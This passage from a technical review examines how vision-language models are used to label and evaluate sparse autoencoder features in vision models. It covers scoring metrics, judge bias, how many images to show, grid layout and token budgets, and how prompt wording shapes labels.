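| Mean activation on generated images | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.008 |
| AUROC | 0.740 | 0.691 | 0.439 |

An IoU of 0.206 is much less impressive given that unrelated labels achieve 0.149. Zhang and colleagues' baseline of 0.005 was far lower because they changed the images, and a feature is probably inactive on most of a random image whatever its label. The CLIP scores for real and unrelated labels differ by about 0.01, so a CLIP score published without a baseline is little evidence of a label's accuracy. The two scores based on generated images separate real labels from unrelated ones much more clearly.

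Which method appears better can also depend on the score used. Across the whole dictionary, labels from masked images had a higher IoU than labels from heatmaps (0.211 against 0.198) but a lower AUROC (0.723 against 0.791).

### Choosing between two held-out images

In this test, a judge receives the label and two held-out images, one of which activates the feature much more than the other. The judge, either a person or a vision-language model, has to pick the image that activates the feature more. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%.

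This reverses the test with generated images, where the label determines the positive images and the activations have to separate them from the controls. Here, the judge uses the label to decide which image has the higher activation, which can reveal that a label is too narrow. For example, the brown beech leaf has an activation of 1.8 and the cactus has 0. "Veins of a fresh green leaf" fits neither image and might lead the judge to choose the cactus because it is green. "Plants" fits both, so the judge has to guess. "Branching veins on a leaf" fits only the beech leaf, so the judge can choose correctly.

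The result depends heavily on how the researcher picks the pairs. If the other image had been a bus, "plants" would have been good enough. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a stricter version for 50 units of Inception v1, in which both images resembled a target image but only one activated the unit. The explanations given to human participants were pictures, not written labels, and one group received no explanation. That control would be useful for written labels too, since people may do better than 50% by picking the more striking image.

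### Human ratings

The most familiar check is to show people a unit's top-activating images and ask how well a label describes them. Bai and colleagues did this for 200 units in each of four layers of ResNet50 and 50 in each of four layers of ResNet18. Three crowdworkers per unit looked at the ten top-activating images and rated labels from four methods. Labels from Bai and colleagues' method averaged more than 4.1 on both networks, and those from the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, averaged 3.67 and 3.52. Bai and colleagues' method had also selected the ten images, which may have given it a slight advantage.

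Human raters notice when a label is absurd, and their ratings don't depend on a segmentation model or an image generator. But Kopf and colleagues object that a high rating shows that the label fits the top-activating images, not that it describes the unit's behaviour as a whole.

Human raters do not always judge the labels themselves. In the survey in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, they compared pairs of image sets without labels. Their agreement with the similarity score rose from 56% when the two sets had nearly equal scores to 94% when the scores were far apart. This supports the similarity score, but a set of very similar images can still receive the wrong label.

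### Why a broad label can score well

Oikarinen and colleagues show the problem with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three, so the right label is "pet". They compute three scores for each label. Recall is the share of activating images that the label fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. IoU, applied here to whole images, is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

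| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron's correct label is "pet", recall scores the broader label "animal" just as highly, and precision gives full marks to the narrower label "dog". Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" alone at the top. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking people whether a label fits the top-activating images measures only recall, so a labeller that answered "an object" every time would score very well.

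Two tests check whether an evaluation formula penalises labels that are too narrow or too broad. The first simulates a narrow label by randomly removing half of a correct label's positive entries, and the second simulates a broad one by adding extra positive entries. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 formulas tested passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two combinations of precision and recall called F1 and AUPRC. AUROC and the difference in mean activation were among those that failed.

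Even a good formula can fail if the test images are poorly chosen. Pearson correlation passed on a representative set of images but failed when half were top-activating and half were random, the design Chiaburu and colleagues use. If a label is too broad and wrongly fits one image in 20, five random images will include none of these about 77% of the time, so the test usually misses the error. Scoring every square separately helps a little, because even a top-activating image has squares where the feature is inactive. Xu and colleagues have no other safeguard, since all their test images come from the top 20.

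### When the judge repeats the labeller's errors

The leaf example assumes that the judge can recognise a leaf. If the judge and the labeller misidentify images in the same way, a wrong label can get a high score.

Chiaburu and colleagues' design can give a wrong label a high score because the same Gemma model writes the labels and predicts the activations, and it relies on LLaVA's captions both times. Suppose a feature is active on lichen and LLaVA always describes lichen as rough tree bark. Gemma would label the feature "tree bark", then predict high activations wherever a caption mentions bark. The correlation would be high even though the label was wrong. Shuffling the captions would not reveal the mistake, because it would break the match between captions and squares whether the label was right or wrong. Chiaburu and colleagues mention that a different model could do each task, but they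 chose to use one for both. Their survey provides an independent check because the participants looked at the pictures, but it covers only two features.

Xu and colleagues' design partly guards against a model agreeing with its own labels. GPT-4o labels the units that respond to images, and Grounded SAM 2, a different kind of system, tests those labels. For the units that respond to text, GPT-4o both writes and tests the labels. Real labels beat the control labels by the widest margin on these text units, 0.240 to 0.149. This doesn't establish that GPT-4o is agreeing with itself, since predicting activations on words may simply be an easier task. Rerunning the text test with a simulator from another developer would help to distinguish between these explanations.

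A judge from a different model family is safer, but it can still be too lenient. GPT-4o was unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' labeller, yet it approved a larger share of the labels than people did. Testing labels with generated images also reduces the problem, because the score depends on the subject model's activations. A wrong label would score well only if the images generated from it still activated the feature. In the lichen example, the generator would draw bark, and the feature would not activate.

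## Number of images, grid layout and resolution

After ranking the images for a feature, a researcher has to choose how many to send to the vision-language model, whether to tile them into one grid, and how large to make them. These choices affect one another because the model has a limited number of image tokens for each picture it receives, and every image added to a grid leaves fewer tokens for the rest.

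### How many images

Published methods use 5 to 36 images per feature. Dravid and colleagues measured the effect of the number of images while studying neurons that recur across independently trained models. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a judge to test whether recurring neurons respond to a single kind of thing more often than other neurons do.

In one study, researchers made 50,000 images with an image generator. For each neuron, they chose the 20 images with the highest activation averaged over patches. They arranged these in a composite with one row per image, showing the image itself, a heatmap of the neuron's activation, and the heatmap laid over the image. The plain copy keeps the original colours visible, but each image takes up three cells. GPT-5.4 answered whether one visual feature explained all 20 responses, and briefly described the feature or explained why there was none. At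 each model size, it judged five separate groups of 100 recurring neurons and five groups of 100 others.

Dravid and colleagues then repeated the judgements with composites of 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 images. The more images GPT-5.4 received, the fewer neurons it judged to have a single meaning, and the share began to level off at around 20 images. The gap between the recurring neurons and the others, which is their main comparison, stayed about the same at every setting. If one study reports that 60% of its neurons have a single meaning using 5 images, and another reports 40% using 20, the two sets of neurons may be equally mixed.

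Simple probability explains at least part of the fall. Take a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of its strongly activating images show cats. If the top $k$ images are like a random draw from these, the chance that all of them show the same kind of thing is

$$P = p^k + (1-p)^k$$

| Images ($k$) | 50% cats | 80% cats | 95% cats |
|---|---|---|---|
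| 2 | 50% | 68% | 91% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 60% |
| 15 | Under 0.1% | 4% | 46% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 36% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 8% |

If 80% of the images that activate a unit show cats, five of them have a one-in-three chance of all showing cats, which would make the unit look like a pure cat detector. The chance falls to 13% with 9 images, about 1% with 20, and 0.4% with 25. Karmacharya and colleagues mention sets of 9 and 25.

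A single car may not change the label, because a labeller could reasonably dismiss one car among 19 cats as an accident. The chance of drawing at least two cars is 26% with five images and 93% with 20.

The formula is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that cats and cars are mixed at random in the ranking. If cats activate the unit more strongly, the first car may not appear until rank 60, and the top 50 images would all show cats. In that case, including images from further down the ranking helps more than adding more from the top. Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale by using every fourth sample.

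Too many images can cause the opposite error. Suppose a feature is active on accordions and the collection contains only 12 of them. With $k = 20$, the last eight images will be things that activate the feature weakly, such as radiators and pleated curtains. The labeller may then report that the images have nothing in common, or offer something vague like "parallel lines". So some of the fall that Dravid and colleagues measured may come from weakly activating images near the end of the list. Choosing $k$ so that the list ends where the activations drop sharply would help.

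The judge also has to decide how broad a description can be and still count as one meaning. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit responding to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. As the number of images grows, a description that covers all of them will usually have to be broader.

### A test on unseen images

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4 could use the 20 pictures to predict a neuron's response to new ones. They took 100 random neurons from one CLIP-style model and repeated the test five times with different neurons. GPT-5.4 received the usual composite, then a second grid of ten plain pictures labelled A to J, and had to name the ones that would activate the neuron. Five of the ten were the next highest in the neuron's ranking, and the other five came at random from the bottom half.

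| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

On average, GPT-5.4 chose about four of the ten pictures. It missed about 1.5 of the five activating pictures and wrongly included about 0.5 of the others, so most of its errors were omissions. This could happen if it noticed only one of the things a mixed neuron responds to, or if its description of a clean neuron was too narrow.

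These results are clearly better than chance, but the test is fairly easy. The inactive pictures come from the bottom half of the ranking, so even an overly broad description would often be good enough. GPT-5.4 also still had the 20 original pictures in its context when it chose, so it could have picked new pictures that looked similar to them without having a good description. A judge given only the written description might well do worse. The test used 20 pictures throughout, so it provides no evidence that 20 leads to better predictions than 5 or 10.

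### One grid or separate images

Models such as Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025, accept several images at once, so the choice between a single grid like Hoang and colleagues' and separate images now depends more on how each layout affects the images. Dravid and colleagues used composites at every value of $k$, so their results don't show whether separate images would have changed the verdicts. The best test would be to give one labeller the same images in both layouts. Without that comparison, the way the models work still gives some reasons to expect a difference.

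The clearest difference between showing images separately and showing them in a grid is the amount of detail the model receives. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 resizes every picture to 896 × 896 pixels and condenses it to 256 vectors. Nine separate images would therefore give the language model 2,304 vectors, while the same nine images in a grid would give it 256.

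The two layouts also differ in where the model compares the images. With separate images, the vision encoder processes each one alone, and the language model has to find what they share. With a grid, the encoder processes all the images together, and its attention layers let each patch draw on patches in other cells. This might make it easier to spot a texture that recurs across the grid, but it might also let information leak between cells, so that the vectors for a blurry brown shape depend partly on a dog in the next cell.

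When images are supplied separately, their order can matter, because a token in most language models can draw only on the tokens before it. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of visual representations for robots, describes how the tokens of later camera views can draw on earlier views when a model receives several. Similarly, a model given top-activating images would process the first without information from the others, and the fifth with information from the first four. The label comes after all the images, so its words can draw on every image, which should limit the effect of order.

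The position of the instruction matters for the same reason. *HIVE-Bench* puts the images before the instruction, so the image tokens cannot depend on it. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes an earlier Google model whose image tokens can depend on the prompt that follows them. With a model that reads strictly from left to right, a researcher could put the instruction first, so that the image tokens could reflect what the labeller is supposed to look for.

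Gemma 3 is an exception to the left-to-right rule. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Gemma 3's language model lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions. Information can therefore move between the cells of a grid in both the encoder and the language model.

None of these works tested whether image order or leakage between grid cells changes a label, but both are easy to check. A researcher can test for order effects by shuffling the images and seeing whether the labels differ more across orders than across repeated runs with the same order. To test for leakage, they can replace one cell with an unrelated image and compare the labeller's descriptions of a neighbouring cell before and after the swap.

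Separate images also make it easier to attach information to each one. Karmacharya and colleagues list the activation strengths below the grid, so their labeller has to match each number to a cell by counting. With separate images, each number can go directly before its image. Dravid and colleagues solve the same problem in their test grid by marking each cell with a letter that GPT-5.4 can use in its answer.

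### Pixels and tokens in each cell

The number of pixels in a grid cell can be a misleading measure of how much detail reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3's encoder divides an 896 × 896 image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The model then averages each 4 × 4 block of patches into one vector, leaving a 16 × 16 grid of 256 image tokens that each cover 56 × 56 pixels.

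In a 3 × 3 grid, each cell is about 299 pixels wide and gets 256/9, or about 28, tokens. In a 5 × 5 grid, each cell is about 179 pixels wide and gets about 10 tokens. A person can usually recognise a photograph at 179 pixels, but the language model receives it as only about ten vectors.

The cells don't divide the tokens evenly either. If the 16 columns of tokens are numbered from left to right, the first boundary in a 3 × 3 grid falls a third of the way through column 6, and the second falls two thirds of the way through column 11. The tokens in those columns average pixels from different images, as do the tokens in two of the rows, so 60 of the 256 tokens contain parts of more than one image. A corner cell fully contains 25 tokens, but the centre cell fully contains only 16.

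A 5 × 5 grid is worse, with 112 shared tokens and only 4 unshared tokens for the centre cell. In a 4 × 4 grid the boundaries fall between tokens, so each of the 16 cells gets 16 tokens and shares none. The centre image of a 3 × 3 grid therefore gets no more unshared tokens than an image in a 4 × 4 grid, although it has more pixels.

For this model, the cells of a 3 × 3 grid share no tokens if each cell is 280 pixels wide instead of 299 and the cells are placed edge to edge from the top left, leaving a blank strip of 56 pixels along the right and bottom edges. Each cell then covers exactly 5 × 5 tokens. This removes only one source of leakage, because the encoder's attention layers can still carry information between cells. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters for labels.

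The figures change a lot between models. The 896-pixel version of PaliGemma has no averaging step, so its language model receives all 4,096 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more flexible method. The user chooses a limit of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per picture, and each token covers 48 × 48 pixels. For a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ and a limit of $N_{\max}$ tokens, the model computes a scaling factor

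$$f = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\max} \cdot 48^2}{H \cdot W}}$$

It multiplies the width and height by $f$, then rounds each down to a multiple of 48. The picture keeps nearly the same proportions and comes close to the limit without exceeding it.

| Model and setting | Width of a square picture after resizing | Tokens | 3 × 3 grid, per cell | 4 × 4 grid, per cell | 5 × 5 grid, per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
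| Gemma 3 | 896 pixels | 256 | 299 pixels, 28 tokens | 224 pixels, 16 tokens | 179 pixels, 10 tokens |
| PaliGemma, 896-pixel version | 896 pixels | 4,096 | 299 pixels, 455 tokens | 224 pixels, 256 tokens | 179 pixels, 164 tokens |
| Gemma 4, limit of 280 | 768 pixels | 256 | 256 pixels, 28 tokens | 192 pixels, 16 tokens | 154 pixels, 10 tokens |
| Gemma 4, limit of 1,120 | 1,584 pixels | 1,089 | 528 pixels, 121 tokens | 396 pixels, 68 tokens | 317 pixels, 44 tokens |

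Gemma 3 and PaliGemma use the same number of pixels for each grid cell, but PaliGemma uses 16 times as many tokens. A complete description of a labelling set-up therefore has to include the model and any resolution setting, as well as the layout and image size (such as "a 3 × 3 grid of 299-pixel images").

Enlarging a picture adds tokens but no detail. If a researcher shrinks each image to a 224-pixel thumbnail before building the grid, Gemma 4 at its highest setting will enlarge the thumbnails to 528 pixels, but they will still be blurred. It makes more sense to build the grid from the original images, so that only the labeller resizes them.

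### How much the extra tokens help

Google DeepMind tested the Gemma 4 models with limits of 1,120 and 280 tokens per image. The results show which kinds of task the models do worse on when an image gets fewer tokens, though none of the tests involved labelling features.

| Benchmark | Model | 1,120 tokens | 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfographicVQA (questions about infographics) | 31B | 92.0 | 82.8 |
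| InfographicVQA | 12B | 88.4 | 58.7 |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics problems with figures) | 31B | 85.6 | 83.4 |
| MATH-Vision | 12B | 79.7 | 76.7 |
| MMMU Pro (questions across many academic subjects) | 31B | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| MMMU Pro | 12B | 69.1 | 67.7 |

Scores on infographics, which often contain small print, fell by 9 points for the 31-billion-parameter model and almost 30 for the 12-billion one. Scores on the other two benchmarks fell by 3 points or less. The 12-billion model may have lost so much on infographics because it has no separate vision encoder and feeds patches almost directly into the language model. However, the smallest model in the family has an encoder and still lost 19 points.

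The same pattern probably applies to labels. The model should still be able to label a feature for elephants or beaches from small cells, because a few tokens are enough to recognise an elephant. It may not be able to label a feature for stitching on leather, printed words or the veins of a leaf. If so, small cells would bias labels towards whole objects and scenes, as well as lowering their average quality. A researcher could test this by labelling the same features from a 5 × 5 grid and from separate images, then counting how many labels in each set name a texture, a part or a piece of text.

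With a heatmap, the subject model's resolution also matters. If the subject model divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each patch is about 13 pixels wide in a 179-pixel cell, and one Gemma 3 token covers more than 16 patches. A feature active on only one or two patches would appear as a small coloured dot whose colour would be averaged with its surroundings.

### Tall composites and size limits

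Dravid and colleagues' composite is an extreme case because it has 20 rows and 3 columns. If each cell is 224 pixels square, a common size for vision models, the composite is 672 pixels wide and 4,480 pixels tall. The labeller's effective input then depends on how it handles tall images.

Some services shrink any picture whose longer side exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1,568 pixels, for example, the composite would shrink to 35% of its size, and each cell would be 78 pixels wide. The limit varies by provider and can change with a new model, so a researcher should look up the current one and save a copy of the picture at its final size. Looking at that copy is the quickest way to check whether the task is still possible.

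Gemma 3 would instead resize the composite to a square, leaving each cell 299 pixels wide but only 45 pixels tall. Each token covers 56 pixels of height, so it would mix at least two pictures. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resizing non-square and large pictures can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, and offers an optional step called Pan & Scan to reduce the problem. Pan & Scan cuts the picture into equal crops, resizes each to 896 × 896, and gives each its own 256 tokens. Five crops would suit this composite because each would contain exactly four rows. Three crops would cut through the seventh and fourteenth pictures.

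*VTCBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, another older Google model, splits images into tiles of 768 × 768 pixels and uses 258 tokens for each tile. The composite would need six tiles and 1,548 tokens, or at most 26 tokens per cell, and all five cuts between tiles would go through rows of pictures.

Gemma 4 keeps the composite's proportions. At the highest setting, the formula gives $f = 0.93$, and the composite measures 576 × 4,128 pixels after rounding. This produces 12 × 86 = 1,032 tokens, or about 17 for each of the 60 cells. At a limit of 280 tokens, each cell would get about 4.

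If each picture takes up three cells and the whole composite has a fixed limit, adding pictures also makes every cell smaller. This could affect the finding that fewer neurons look clean when the judge receives more pictures. The next table applies Gemma 4's highest setting to the six values of $k$ that Dravid and colleagues tried. They used GPT-5.4, which may resize pictures differently, so the figures only illustrate the size of the problem.

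| Pictures ($k$) | Composite, width × height | Cell after resizing | Tokens per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 672 × 448 | 640 × 648 | 180 |
| 5 | 672 × 1,120 | 400 × 413 | 72 |
| 10 | 672 × 2,240 | 288 × 293 | 37 |
| 15 | 672 × 3,360 | 224 × 237 | 23 |
| 20 | 672 × 4,480 | 192 × 206 | 17 |
| 50 | 672 × 11,200 | 128 × 131 | 7 |

Going from 2 to 50 pictures cuts the tokens per cell by a factor of about 25. GPT-5.4 may have found fewer single meanings at $k = 50$ because the extra pictures revealed second meanings, because it could no longer make out what the pictures shared, or both. This problem affects the comparison between recurring and other neurons less, since both groups had composites of the same size. But the levelling-off near 20 is weaker evidence that 20 pictures are enough, because the cells were probably changing size at the same time.

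Using a 50-row composite every time and leaving the unused rows blank would separate the two effects. The cells would then be equally small at every $k$, so any change in the verdicts would come from the number of pictures. Sending the pictures separately would also work, provided they all fit.

### When the images do not fit

Separate images keep their detail but take up more of the context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *ANYBOTTLE*, which builds image classifiers from a small selection of SAE features. They kept about 34 of the dictionary's 8,192 features for an easy ten-class problem and 447 for photographs of skin lesions.

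To name these features, they used an agent, a language model that writes and runs its own experiments. The agent ran locally on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model, with a context window of about 32,000 tokens. Its tools gave it access to each feature's 15 top-activating images, but the images were too large to include in the prompt, so the same Qwen model first described the top four in words. The agent received this description, the four activation values, and an instruction to base its label on the description and its later experiments.

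Shrinking the images would probably have made room for all 15 in the context window, if they entered it as ordinary image tokens. *HIVE-Bench* lists 64 tokens for a 256 × 256 image in a smaller model from the same family. At that rate, 15 such images would take 960 tokens. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels they would take 15,360, nearly half the window, and the agent also needed space for its code and results from up to 25 rounds of experiments.

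Replacing the images with a summary brings back the weakness of Bai and colleagues' captions, because the agent has no direct evidence of anything the summary leaves out. Using only four images adds to the risk. For the unit with 80% cats, there would be a 41% chance that all four images show the same kind of thing. The agent can still discover what is missing by generating or editing pictures and measuring how the feature responds, but only if it tries the right experiment.

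Stammer and colleagues describe a feature that was mislabelled "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet". Several of its top-activating images show handles that look more like part of a chainsaw, one of the ten classes in that dataset, and the researchers think the visual similarity caused the mistake. They don't attribute it to the summary, but if the summary had already called the handles fuel nozzles, the agent would have had little reason to test a picture of a chainsaw.

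## The wording of the prompt

The label also depends on the written instruction given with the images. Four of the studies print their instructions in full, and these differ more than one would expect from the labels.

| | Karmacharya and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the task is introduced | SAE features, each looking for one thing | An expert analysing visual patterns | Images that highlight some element | Neurons, each looking for one thing |
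| Activation strengths as numbers | One per image, 0 to 10 | None | None | 0 to 10, for words only |
| Worked examples | Three, with images | Two sample answers, no images | None | Eight, with images |
| Form of answer | The end of a sentence | One phrase in brackets | One sentence with a fixed opening | One sentence |
| Way to report "no common concept" | None | None | None | None |

Karmacharya et al. and Xu et al. use similar wording because both followed OpenAI's 2023 work on text neurons. Xu et al. also tell GPT-4o "Don't list examples of words", which is of little use for a unit that responds only to images.

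### The role and the task

Tang and colleagues begin the prompt by telling the labeller that it is an expert, but they don't report whether this improves the labels.

The description of the task probably matters more. Karmacharya and colleagues tell GPT-5.5 that each feature looks for some particular thing, which is false for a mixed feature. Ferrando and colleagues don't mention features or neurons, but they ask for a single description that covers all the images, so they make much the same assumption.

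For faulty pictures, Tang and colleagues tell the labeller that the images share a pattern that makes them physically impossible, then ask what the pattern is. The features came from a small classifier trained to detect such faults, so the premise was often reasonable. But the labeller has no obvious way to respond that the premise is wrong for a particular feature. The same prompt mentions extra fingers and legs, and several published labels mention additional or multiple limbs. The images may well show these, or the labeller may be repeating the prompt. Asking a neutral question about the same images would help distinguish these explanations.

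The task description can also rule out some kinds of label. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in each image and asked it to name classes of objects or a general scenario, so a unit that responds to a texture or a colour could hardly get a correct label.

Ferrando and colleagues tell the labeller that the element could be anything from a low-level visual feature to an abstract concept. This allows for textures, shapes and colours without naming them, but doesn't guarantee that the labeller will notice them. Ferrando and colleagues used nearly the same wording for steering and for top-activating images, and found steering particularly good at producing labels for low-level features, so the difference presumably came from the evidence.

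### Worked examples

A worked example shows the labeller what a finished answer looks like. Karmacharya and colleagues include three, each with a 3 × 3 grid and activation strengths. The answers are "white and brown dogs", "vibrant yellow and orange colors" and "spiders on a spider web". The second shows that a colour is an acceptable answer, a point missing from the instruction. All three are short phrases that name one thing or one small scene, so they also show the labeller that it should give a single, brief answer.

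Tang and colleagues supply only sample answers, "Animal wildlife in natural habitats" and "Strawberry-based dessert or dish", both of which describe objects or scenes. Many of the printed labels have a similar form, such as "Human faces and figures in indoor and outdoor settings". However, another label is "Blue as a dominant or prominent color", so the examples did not prevent the labeller from naming a colour.

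Examples in the prompt probably influence the labels, but none of these studies tested this. One simple test is to label the same features twice, once with examples about objects and once with examples about textures, and count how many labels change category. Another is to search the finished labels for words from the examples. If an example mentions a spider, and "spider" appears in the labels far more often than spiders appear in the image collection, the labels are picking up words from the examples.

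Examples that include images also make each request longer. With three worked examples, GPT-5.5 receives four grids for every feature, and only one of them shows the feature it has to label.

### Activation strengths

Karmacharya and colleagues list nine numbers in reading order and explain that a higher number means a stronger activation. Xu and colleagues explain that their scale sets negative activations to 0 and the unit's maximum to 10. The mean scores of the nine leaf-vein images, rescaled this way and rounded, are 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5.

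These numbers could help the labeller weight the images, but they could also mislead it. The birch leaf held in a hand gets a 5, while the fig leaf gets a 10, perhaps only because the birch leaf takes up less of the picture. Without an explanation of this, the labeller could wrongly describe the feature as responding more strongly to close-ups. If a researcher lists mean activations, it makes sense to explain in the prompt that they depend on both the size of the active region and the strength of the response.

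Rescaling also removes the difference between strong and weak features. A feature whose highest activation is 0.3 gets a 10 for its top image, just like one whose highest activation is 30. If a feature's top nine images have almost equal activations, their rescaled scores will all be 10 or close to it, which adds no information beyond the images themselves.

### One answer, several answers or none

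Suppose a feature is active on striped fabric and zebra crossings, but not on other stripes. Its nine top-activating images are five striped shirts, a deckchair and three crossings. Of eight held-out images, the feature is active on four (a striped shirt, a deckchair and two crossings) and inactive on the other four (a zebra, a tiger, a Venetian blind and a plain white shirt).

| Instruction | Plausible label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
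|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give exactly one description | "Alternating light and dark stripes" | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Give one or more descriptions | "Striped fabric; zebra crossings" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give one description, or reply that there is none | "No common concept" | – | – | – |

Requiring a single answer strongly favours one that fits all nine images. "Stripes" fits, but it wrongly predicts that the feature will be active on the zebra, the tiger and the blind. The labeller could also leave out the crossings and answer "striped fabric", which would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.5. Neither answer shows that the feature is mixed.

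*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron that is active on military ships and aircraft and also on bald eagles. A labeller forced to give one answer might call it "symbols of American power". That label would imply that the neuron is also active on the American flag, which someone would have to check. The paper's method can instead describe a neuron with several concepts, each with its own weight, or with a single concept when one is enough.

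If the prompt lets the labeller list several concepts, the labeller may split one meaning into pieces, such as "green leaves; autumn leaves; fossil leaves" for the leaf-vein feature. This list fits all nine top-activating images but misses what they share. Requiring a fixed number of concepts makes the problem worse. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* asked GPT-4 for the top three concepts for each neuron, so even a neuron with one clear meaning would get three. It then kept only one concept per neuron, so a mixed neuron lost its other meanings anyway.

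Labels that list several concepts are also harder to score. An image generator given "striped fabric and zebra crossings" may draw someone in a striped shirt crossing the road. It's better to generate images for each concept separately and check that the feature is active on each set.

Letting the labeller refuse to name a concept helps researchers estimate how many features have no clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues allowed refusals, and Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly whether one visual feature explained the images. But the labeller may answer "no common concept" because the feature has two clear meanings, as in the example, because it has no recognisable meaning, or because the labeller failed to identify what the images share. The researcher cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

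Tang and colleagues ask the labeller to identify whether a common pattern exists, but then require exactly one pattern in a fixed format, which leaves no clear way to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues' fixed opening, "The highlighted element in the image is a", has a similar effect because it is hard to complete with a refusal or a list. This may have contributed to Gemma 3 27B describing a bird when shown a blank picture, although the smaller Gemma models did not make this mistake with the same opening.

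A reasonable compromise would be to ask for one description if a specific one fits every image. If none does, the model would list up to three descriptions with the numbers of the images each one fits, and if that also fails, it would report that there is no pattern. For the striped feature, the reply might assign images 1 to 6 to fabric and 7 to 9 to crossings, which a person could check in a few seconds. This suggestion is based on the errors above and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

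### General or specific labels

Ferrando and colleagues tell the labeller to "Favor a more general interpretation". For the leaf-vein feature, this could prevent a label that mentions only green leaves, but it could equally lead the labeller to replace "branching veins on a leaf" with "plants".

The instruction does not always produce short or broad labels. With the same instruction in the steering prompt, one label begins "Long, receding perspective created by converging lines" and goes on to mention depth and distance. It is impossible to say how much the instruction changed the labels without a second set written under a request for specific answers.

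Tang and colleagues' prompt includes the instruction "Only answer in general". They probably wanted one answer for the whole set of images, since they then rule out analysing each image separately, but a labeller could easily read the instruction as a request for a vague answer. Some of their labels are very vague, such as "Everyday objects and scenes depicted in the images". The instruction could be responsible for this, but so could the captions, the features themselves or the choice of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

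The human check would not have caught this problem. Four people each judged whether the label matched the image in 2,790 pairs, and they accepted 93% of them. Every image activated the labelled feature, so the test measured only recall.

The judge's prompt can also favour broad labels. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 decide whether the labels of active features fit 400 test images, and told it to reject a label only if it clearly did not apply. This sensibly protects abstract labels from unfair rejection, but it also makes vague labels easy to accept. The problem matters less for their main comparison, between familiar and unfamiliar images, because the same rule applied to both groups.

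It would be more precise to ask for the narrowest description that still fits the active region in every image. In the leaf example, this would favour "branching veins on a leaf" over both worse labels, though the labeller would still have to recognise the veins.

### Masks and overlays

When researchers mark the active regions, all the images share the marking. A labeller shown five pictures covered in black squares could reasonably answer "pixelated images". Ferrando and colleagues therefore explain what the mask or the green heatmap means and tell the labeller to ignore its appearance.

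Telling the labeller to ignore visual effects added to the images could hide a real property of the feature. A labeller told to ignore a green overlay may also ignore the green of the grass underneath, and one told to ignore a pixelated effect may miss a feature for mosaics. To check for the first problem, a researcher can repeat the request with a heatmap in another colour and see whether "green" appears in or disappears from the label. To avoid the second, the researcher can use a heatmap instead of the mask.

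Ferrando and colleagues changed both the images and the wording when they switched from masks to heatmaps, so the differences in their scores don't isolate the effect of the instruction to ignore the marking.

### What researchers have measured

The vision studies above compare images, labellers or labelling methods, and keep the wording fixed or change it along with something else. For a controlled comparison of prompts, one has to turn to text. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, tested five ways of presenting the same evidence about neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's original prompt lists every token next to its activation. The alternatives are as follows:

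- Summary gives the plain text, then a list of the most strongly activating tokens.
- Highlight gives the text with brackets around those tokens.
- Highlight and summary combines the two.
- The last version also adds the activation values of the highlighted tokens.

The researchers scored the labels by simulation. In a separate test, five of them rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each label, giving 240 sets of ratings for each labeller.

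| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

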